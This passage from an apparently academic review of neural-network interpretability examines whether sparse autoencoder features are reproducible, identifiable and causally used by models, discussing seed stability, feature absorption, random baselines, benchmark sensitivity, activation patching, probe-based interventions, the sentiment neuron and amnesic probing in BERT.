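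3. It rewrites reasoning that activated the feature, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. This counts as a miss if the activity falls below 5 per cent of that highest level.
4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it has three false alarms and three misses, and then gives a verdict.

Gemini rejected all 248 candidates, 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the top features in one model, one at a time. This never improved accuracy on two sets of difficult questions and usually reduced it, although they don't consider such steering a good test of what a feature encodes.

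The results are strong evidence against naming a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. In this test, a few well-chosen counterexamples are enough to reject a feature that is right most of the time. The Arabic feature also had false alarms and misses, though when it was strongly active the text was almost always Arabic. Ma and colleagues cut the text into pieces of 64 tokens, which may be too short to contain much of an argument. They also examined only the features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text, one at a time, and they allow that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. If so, a probe that combines features could detect reasoning even though no single feature does.

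## Whether learned features belong to the network or to the method

A better name could rescue many of the features that Ma and colleagues rejected. No name would help if a feature were a product of the SAE, with nothing in the network corresponding to it. Researchers test for this by changing the SAE or the network and checking which features come back. If a dictionary recovers the network's own concepts, then:

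- training it again from different random weights should give the same features;
- a larger dictionary should add features without replacing the earlier ones;
- other data containing the same concepts should give the same features;
- an untrained network, which has learned no concepts, should not give such features.

The first three predictions assume that the network has one correct list of directions and that training an SAE can find it. The third also assumes that concepts occur in similar combinations across datasets, because an SAE trained on data where dogs and cars usually appear together may learn a "dog-and-car" feature. The fourth assumes that everything an SAE finds is due to the network's training, but even random weights preserve much of the input's structure, as the probes on an untrained ELMo showed.

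A dictionary could also pass the first test and still be wrong. In the two-neuron network, sparsity favours a six-element dictionary with one element for each non-zero state. Many runs might agree on those six elements, although the network represents only three concepts.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if only one dictionary, ignoring the order and scale of its features, could have produced the activation vectors. Order and scale are ignored because reordering the features leaves the vectors unchanged, as does doubling the length of a feature's direction while halving its activity.

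Suppose first that a researcher knows all the directions and only has to work out which are active. As Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, explain, the answer is unique if few enough directions are active and the directions are distinct enough. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a classical form of this condition:

*μ* < 1 / (2*k* − 1)

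Here *k* is the largest number of active directions, and *μ* is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. In the two-neuron network *μ* is 0.5, so the condition holds for one concept at a time but fails for two. A dog with a car gives (0.5, 0.87), and so does the tree direction with an activity of −1. Forbidding negative activities removes this ambiguity, but having no concepts active still looks the same as having all three active.

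The condition is very conservative. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a realistic size for an SAE, the largest similarity is about 0.14, so the condition guarantees a unique answer only for up to four active directions. SAEs typically use dozens or hundreds. But recovery often works with far more active directions than the condition covers. Choi and colleagues made synthetic 768-dimensional vectors from 3,072 random directions, with about 60 active at a time, and ordinary SAEs found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones.

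The problem is harder when the directions are unknown too. Choi and colleagues cite a proof that alternating between estimating the activities and updating the dictionary can recover both, but the proof assumes plenty of data and a starting point close to the true dictionary. SAEs usually start from random directions. Their training objective also has many local optima (dictionaries that no small change would improve), and different runs can end at different dictionaries.

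Without some assumption such as sparsity, an unsupervised method cannot identify the factors that produced its data, even if the data are unlimited. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for data produced by two or more independent, continuously varying factors. For example, suppose pictures vary independently in brightness and size, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. The sum and difference of the two, suitably scaled, are also independent bell curves with that spread. A method that receives only the pictures therefore cannot determine whether the "real" factors are brightness and size or their sum and difference. They showed that infinitely many such alternatives always exist.

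The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that favours one answer. Searching for sparse features assumes structure of this kind. The assumption fails where concepts are common, as in the two-neuron network, or where they vary smoothly.

### Different starting weights

The simplest test is to train two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features and the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder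 directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent of them between two seeds. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or allowing more of them to be active reduced it.

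Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72). The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. So a researcher with only the second SAE would have missed an interpretable feature.

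Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature had a match in the other 95, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match in 75 per cent of them. About half of the features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and a tenth were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Unstable features were active less than half as often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstructed vectors or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

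On this evidence the disagreement is real but mostly concerns features of little importance. More training doesn't remove it, since about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. The type of SAE matters more:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
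| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the rebuilt vectors account for. The most repeatable SAE in the table is also the least accurate, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to prefer an SAE.

Runs can also agree because they weren't independent. Archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from real activation vectors, appeared much more stable than standard ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes that gain to the runs sharing their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar worry about a study that matched features between layers of the Gemma 2 models, because the developers had trained all the SAEs with the same seed.

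Gerasimov and colleagues propose a partial explanation for the instability. They made synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds agreed on the other 80, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different seeds also occupied roughly the same region of activation space. But that region's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of that of the whole space, so agreement on it is far less informative than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

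### Larger dictionaries

One feature often splits into several in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. A larger dictionary has room for finer concepts, such as "corgi" as well as "dog", so splitting is a problem only if there is supposed to be one correct list of features.

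Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define a canonical list as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no item breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the rebuilt vectors, that feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes them worse, the feature duplicates something already there. In an SAE with 1,536 features on GPT-2, 657 features, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Features of this kind generally improved the smaller SAE, so it was incomplete. The same thing happened at each larger size they tested this way, up to 12,288.

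To test whether features can be broken into simpler ones, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt the direction of an Albert Einstein feature from elements for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such elements, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

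The incompleteness result is the stronger of the two. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, which left much of the "Einstein" direction unexplained. Approximating that direction by a sum of parts also doesn't show that the network builds it from them. The network might have a direction for Einstein in its own right, which lies near "scientist" because the two predict similar words.

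Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, as with "Lily" and female names, is a worse fault than splitting because it makes the general feature unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty favours this whenever one concept implies another. Suppose that dog and corgi have directions of length 1 at right angles, and that a picture of a corgi gives the sum of the two. The SAE can move a share *δ* of the dog direction into the corgi feature. On corgis, the dog feature's activity then drops to 1 − *δ*, while the corgi feature's direction becomes corgi + *δ* × dog, with length √(1 + *δ*²). The rebuilt vector is exactly the same, but the penalty for the picture, before multiplying by *λ*, is

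(1 − *δ*) + √(1 + *δ*²),

which falls from 2 when *δ* is 0 to 1.62 when it is 0.5 and 1.41 when it is 1. At that point the "dog" feature responds to every dog except corgis. Since the objective itself rewards this, different seeds may well agree on it, and comparing them would not expose the mistake.

### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word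 a new random vector.

The likely reason is that text is sparse before any network processes it, since each passage contains only a few of the many possible words. If an input is a sparse sum *Dz* and a layer multiplies it by random weights *W*, the result is *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse activities *z* and a new set of directions *WD*. If an SAE finds a feature for the word "lion" in such a layer, the layer does carry that information, but training did not put it there.

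Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few words at every depth. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. Their result applies to the average score, which can be as high for a dictionary of single-word features as for one that includes features for deception or errors in computer code.

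Seed stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although language models could still describe many of the features well. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that training gives activation vectors a structure that different SAEs can consistently find.

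### Dictionaries that are partly random

Comparing against a random network tests whether a score depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the scores depend on what the SAE itself has learned.

They began with synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time: top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. They counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. In the first version, where all the directions were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK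 recovered three), although each explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

In the second version a few directions were common and most were rare, as seems to be true of real concepts. All four types reached an explained variance of 0.71. Top-k recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. This result is also relevant to the prediction about other data, because changing which concepts are common should change which ones an SAE finds.

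Top-k's success in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three failed because of how they were trained. The figures depend heavily on the set-up. Twenty active directions in 100 dimensions is about three times as crowded as the 160 in 2,304 that Korznikov and colleagues used on a real model. In the less crowded synthetic data of Choi and colleagues, ReLU and top-k SAEs both did well with 3,072 directions, but top-k failed with 12,288. Both studies show that an SAE can rebuild vectors fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

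Nobody knows the right directions for real activation vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted SAEs for comparison. The first has decoder directions frozen at random values. In the second, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third has a frozen random encoder and learns only its thresholds and its decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active, on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

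| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single feature on labelled concepts | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test measures whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and predict which passages would activate them. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder was kept near its starting values scored 0.88.

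They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. This slightly overstates the baselines' performance, because one baseline comes closest on labelled concepts and another on editing, and none of the three comes close on every measure. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and significantly higher scores for labelled concepts and for editing in about two-thirds.

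The baselines are also less random than they may sound. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn when each feature should be active, which is what tests based on descriptions and labelled concepts measure. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction lying close enough to a given concept's direction to reach it is below one in 10³¹⁵. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still gain a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in 2,304 dimensions, so a feature can learn a lot about a concept while staying near its random start.

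The baselines do show that these scores are weak evidence. If an SAE whose directions can't line up with the network's concepts gets 0.73 for editing, a trained SAE's 0.72 is no reason to think that its directions line up. The trained SAE's features aren't necessarily arbitrary, since a good SAE and a poor one can get the same score on an easy test. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs as such.

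### What the benchmarks can detect

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known directions and compared their scores on versions of the standard tests with how well they had recovered those directions. When a probe could use the 16 best features to detect a single true direction, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, so the test could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Their recovery of the true directions, measured by average cosine similarity, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

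Another test measures how well deleting features removes a misleading association from a probe. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true directions, and it scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real model, scores on this test and a related one could fall as training went on.

This supports the view that the near-ties reported by Korznikov and colleagues come partly from insensitive tests. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the standard one-feature test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds. But the audit is not evidence in favor of SAEs. If the tests can't detect a trained SAE's advantage, the high scores in earlier papers can't establish one either. Chanin found that the most reliable test was a version of the probing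 test that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but similar SAEs were hard to rank even with this test.

### Sparse coding built for consistency

Choi and colleagues tried to fix the method. They suspected that errors in an SAE's one-step calculation of feature activities spoil the dictionary. When they kept a trained ReLU dictionary fixed and searched for the best activities for each input, the correlation with the true activities rose from 0.83 to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, does without the encoder and repeats three steps during training:

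1. For each input, search for sparse activities that rebuild the activation vector from the current dictionary.
2. Keep the same features active, but recalculate their activities without the sparsity penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, with a penalty for features that are active together and point in similar directions.

In 16 synthetic settings, ConSDL recovered the true directions and activities almost perfectly, including where ordinary SAEs failed. On two image models and two small language models, its matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activities had a correlation of 0.78. The similarity was only 1.9 per cent higher than the strongest rival's, and the correlation was 13.3 per cent higher. In the synthetic settings, methods that agreed more across seeds also recovered the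 true features better, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activities. If real activation vectors resemble the synthetic ones, agreement across seeds is a useful sign of accurate recovery when the true features are unknown.

ConSDL shows that some seed dependence comes from how SAEs are trained, but it doesn't produce a canonical list of features. In the image model CLIP, a feature for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six features in a larger one, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ConSDL's features were also no better overall than ordinary ones at detecting labelled concepts. Its search also raises the concern of Bricken and colleagues about features that the network itself can't access.

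### Concepts that fill a curve or a surface

Some disagreement between dictionaries may arise because a concept has no single direction. Bhalla and colleagues recorded activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed only in one respect, such as the day of the week, the year, the temperature or a colour. The vectors for days formed a ring, in order, and those for colours formed a curved surface. When the researchers gradually moved a vector from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which is some evidence that the ring affects the model's predictions.

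Suppose an SAE is trained on inputs that each mention one day of the week, and the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Three features at 120 degrees to one another, like the dog, car and tree directions, can rebuild every day exactly with at most two active at a time, but none of them stands for a day. If all the days are equally common, the average total activity is between 1.64 and 1.66 whichever way the three features point. The sparsity penalty is therefore almost the same for every orientation, and training with a different seed can produce a different one. When dogs, cars and trees were rare, the penalty was clearly lowest for one orientation. A dictionary with room for seven features can have one for each day, which lowers the total to 1, but then no single feature shows the order of the days.

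Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution "capture", because a small fixed group of features covers the whole shape, and the second "shattering". In Llama they mostly found a mixture they call "dilution", in which many features overlap and each is active on part of the shape. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. On average across five types of SAE, rebuilding a shape well took many more features than the shape had dimensions.

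Looking at features one at a time would therefore miss the ring. To find such shapes without labels, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they were active together either more often or less often than the rest of the dictionary would predict. Features that divide up a ring are rarely active together, so a strong negative association also counts as a link. Grouping features by similar directions failed. Their method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one they hadn't looked for, about degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. They warn that it is unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

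They also suggest that seed instability may reflect different but equally valid ways of dividing up the same shape. The ring example shows how this could happen, and the explanation fits the finding that unstable features share a region of activation space. But nobody has shown that the unstable features are mainly those that cover curves. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to fragments of words, which don't obviously form a curve.

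### Several useful dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Both positions are close to Richmond's view of representation as a modelling aid, and a useful decomposition is enough for many purposes. For example, the feature for Supreme Court citations can help someone find such citations whether or not training with another seed would have produced it.

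The pragmatic view is a problem when a researcher wants to conclude that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary without a feature for lying is poor evidence that the model won't lie, because another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one. Combining runs helps to some extent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the features that reappeared most often. After a little further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activation vectors about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. It would still leave out any concept that each run tends to miss. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, those were the rare concepts.

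## Testing whether the network uses the information

The network might not use what a dictionary's features detect, even if training finds the same features with every random seed. Suppose the two-neuron network gains a third neuron, which is 1 when the picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and the reading step gives this neuron a weight of zero. The neuron is perfectly selective for dogs. A linear probe can detect dogs from it without error, even in pictures that also contain a car and a tree, and a sparse autoencoder could easily learn a feature that points along it. But deleting the neuron would not change the output for any picture.

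Selective neurons, accurate probes and named features all show how a layer's activity relates to the input. Whether the network uses that information depends on what later layers do with the activity, so to test this, researchers have to change the activity and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping activity

In both ablation and steering, the researcher has to choose a value for the unit, and the network may never produce that value by itself. Activation patching takes the value from another input instead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the steps:

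1. Run the network on input A and store the activity of one component, such as a layer.
2. Run the network on input B, but replace that component's activity with the stored activity.
3. Compare the output with the usual outputs for A and B.

For example, A could be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B could be "The Colosseum is in". If the patched run continues with "Paris" rather than "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark or its city, and changing that information changes the answer.

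Replacing a layer's whole activation vector changes everything the layer carries. To test one direction *v* of length 1, a researcher can replace only the component along it:

*h*ᴮ + (*v*·*h*ᴬ − *v*·*h*ᴮ)*v*

Here *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ are the activation vectors for the two inputs. The result matches *h*ᴬ along *v* and *h*ᴮ in every direction perpendicular to *v*.

Patching combines parts of activations from two real inputs, but the combination may not be realistic. In the two-neuron network, a car gives (−0.5, 0.87) and a dog gives (1, 0). Replacing the car vector's component along the dog direction with the dog's gives (1, 0.87), which no picture produces. The reading step then gives 1 for dog and 0.25 for car, whereas a real picture of both would give 0.5 for each.

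### Harding's interventions

Harding sets out what an ideal intervention would do. Her difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so she uses probes as stand-ins for them. A probe qualifies if it predicts the property well on new inputs and is a plausible model of what the later layers do. For example, she suggests that it should be linear, and that no smaller probe of the same type should do as well. The test then has four steps:

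1. Fit several qualifying probes for the property of interest.
2. Fit probes for other properties that might affect the output.
3. Change the activation vector so that the probes for the property of interest give different predictions, while the other probes' predictions stay almost the same.
4. Feed the changed vector to the rest of the network and compare the outputs.

The three interventions differ in how they change the predictions and in which result counts as evidence.

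| Intervention | Effect on every probe for the property | Most useful inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Its prediction becomes less certain | Ones the network gets right | The output gets worse in a way that fits the property, so the network was using the information |
| Modify | Its prediction moves towards a label that the researcher chooses | Any for which an explanation predicts a change | The output changes as the explanation predicts |
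| Correct | Its prediction moves towards the true label | Ones the network gets wrong | The output improves in a way that fits the property, so the vector was misrepresenting the input |

Researchers can use "modify" and "correct" to test for misrepresentation. To test whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb in Harding's example, a researcher would change each component's activation vector in turn until the probes predict "noun". If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original vector had misrepresented the word.

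The same test could be applied to InceptionV1's neuron for cats and the fronts of cars, to check whether its response to a car is a mistaken signal for a cat. If probes on the whole layer predict "no cat" because of the activity of other neurons, the layer's activation vector doesn't misrepresent the picture. If the probes predict "cat", and changing the layer's activity so that they predict "no cat" makes the network more confident that the picture shows a car, there is good reason to call the original state an error. This helps with the disjunction problem because it relies on evidence about how later layers use a unit's activity, rather than on a list of inputs that excite the unit. Whether the state counts as an error still depends on the task the researcher specifies.

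The requirement to leave other properties alone is especially hard to meet in superposition. In the two-neuron network, a picture with a car and a tree but no dog gives (−1, 0). Removing the component along the dog direction leaves (0, 0), so the reading step no longer shows either the car or the tree. A researcher who measured only the drop in accuracy might conclude that the network used information about dogs. Harding treats such damage, on inputs where the property should not matter, as a sign that the intervention has disturbed something else.

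Correction can also fail because the layer cannot represent every combination of objects. A dog, a car and a tree together also give (0, 0), which the reading step wrongly treats as an empty picture. Adding the dog direction makes the vector represent the dog, and adding the car direction as well makes it represent both. Adding the tree direction then returns the vector to (0, 0). The layer can represent any two of the three correctly, but not all three at once.

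No real experiment can fit every qualifying probe or check every other property. A researcher who misses the format that the network relies on may wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information. The opposite error can occur when the intervention disturbs a property that the researcher did not check. Harding recommends fitting many probes, because they take little compute, and comparing each intervention with random changes of a similar kind. When two properties usually occur together, a researcher can also run the test on inputs where they do not.

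### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported one of the best-known selective neurons in a language model. The researchers trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they fitted a classifier to the network's activity, they found one neuron that was especially predictive of sentiment. On film reviews, a threshold on this neuron alone separated positive from negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096.

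The researchers also fixed the neuron's value while the model wrote. Holding it at 1 produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and holding it at −1 produced complaints, though some of these contained positive sentences. This is much better evidence of a causal role than the accuracy figure, because it shows that changing the neuron changes what the model writes.

If the other 4,095 neurons together carried the same information about sentiment as this one, adding them to the classifier would still improve it very little. The small gap in accuracy is therefore not enough to justify Radford and colleagues' inference that this neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

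Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the sentiment neuron. A classifier's ability to detect sentiment barely fell and sometimes improved. The same classifier did better with 100 randomly chosen neurons as its input than with the sentiment neuron. So the information was widely distributed, and the sentiment neuron was a convenient place to read it. This result doesn't conflict with the steering experiment, because it concerns what a classifier can decode. The neuron can influence the model's writing even if other neurons carry the same information.

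Later research studied directions rather than single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of models a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour. It also found that the models represent sentiment elsewhere in the text as well as at emotionally charged words, so an experiment that changes activity only at those words could miss some of it.

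### Removing selective neurons

A famous neuron may not be typical. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective neurons matter more than others in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each neuron's selectivity for its preferred class using essentially the CCMAS measure, then set the neuron's activity to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. In the convolutional networks, they zeroed each neuron at all image positions at once.

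In the digit network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important than others. Mutual information, which is also high for neurons that carry information about several classes, did not predict damage any better.

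These results undermine the assumption that the neurons with the clearest labels are the ones the network depends on. They are weaker evidence that selective neurons do nothing, because Morcos and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy averaged over all classes. Removing a neuron that matters for only one of ImageNet's thousand classes can ruin accuracy on that class while barely changing the average. Morcos and colleagues also tested selectivity only for classes, so a neuron that responds to fur or wheels could count as unselective. They acknowledge that their conclusion may not extend to such neurons.

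The result also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activity. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero, although one might expect the reverse if zero is an unnatural value. A likely reason is that their networks use ReLU, so a selective neuron is at zero for most inputs and rarely takes its average value. The average is the safer replacement only if the unit's activity is usually close to it.

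### Amnesic probing

To test whether a network uses information that a probe can decode, researchers can delete it from the activation vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammatical and other properties of words in BERT's last layer:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.
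4. Pass the vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measure how often it still gives the right word.

Removing directions can hurt BERT's performance whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, BERT received the word itself and only had to reproduce it, which it did about 94 per cent of the time before any removal.

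| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Correct words afterwards | Correct words after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
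| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest result is that removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe can detect them far better than by guessing. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information or something closely tied to it.

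In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct label as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. For most properties this restored accuracy to more than 92 per cent, so losing the property could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to only 73.8 per cent. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them destroys nearly all the information they hold, as the random control confirms. The 87-point fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that these relations in particular matter to BERT.

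Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance (0.085, *p* = 0.871). This supports their conclusion less strongly than the phrase-boundary result does, because it rests on only six properties and the damage was always greater when more directions were removed (from 22 to 738). In the same figures, the correlation is about 0.58 if one counts only the damage beyond that caused by removing random directions, though six properties are too few to establish that either. A network may not use a property that a probe can decode, but these data can't show that decodability is no guide to use.

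Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, BERT got about 58 per cent of words right before any information was removed. Removing information about the ends of phrases reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions reduced it by 0.4. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so a later nonlinear step might still recover some of the information.

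### Features that steer without detecting

Researchers can compare the effects of removing a sparse autoencoder's feature and forcing it on. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did both in a small artificial network with known directions. The network compressed 32 concepts into eight neurons and kept 22 of them. Bal trained two top-k sparse autoencoders with 128 features on its activation vectors, a good one with four features active at a time and a poor one with 13. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature with the most similar decoder direction, treating opposite directions as equivalent. A similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a match.

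According to the abstract, up to 77 per cent of the features passing this test in the poor SAE were "causally inert". That figure is misleading because it refers to 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a similarity above 0.90. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, 18 of the 22 pairs in the poor SAE passed the test, and 3 of those 18 were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert.

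"Inert" here also means only that the feature was never active in 500 inputs that contained the concept. Removing such a feature can't change anything, because its activity is already zero. The figure therefore measures how often a decoder direction matches the concept while the encoder fails to detect it, not how often the network doesn't use an active feature.

The good SAE's failures arose because the network had stored some concepts as pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, and the SAE used one feature for each pair. One such feature was active for every input with concept 1, and removing it reduced that concept's output 535 times as much as it changed the others on average. Concept 8 points the other way, and an SAE's feature activities cannot be negative, so the feature was never active for concept 8 and could not detect it. But when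 Bal forced the feature to a negative value, the output for concept 8 rose 310 times as much as the others changed.

A feature can also detect a concept without steering the model's output. When Palit and colleagues removed features that contributed only to a toxicity probe, the probe's score fell sharply but the model's next word stayed the same. Both results are possible because detection depends on the encoder, while steering depends on the decoder and later layers. Bal therefore recommends separate tests for features meant for monitoring and features meant for steering.

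The evidence from a real model is much weaker. Bal tested 83 concepts, each defined by a few prompts, on an SAE for GPT-2, and lowered the similarity required for a match to 0.5. Even then, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features was inert. Removing a matched feature typically changed the model's preference for words related to its concept only 1.6 times as much as its preference for the other concepts' words. The much larger ratios in the artificial network come from a setting where the right directions exist and each concept appears alone.

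### Backup copies

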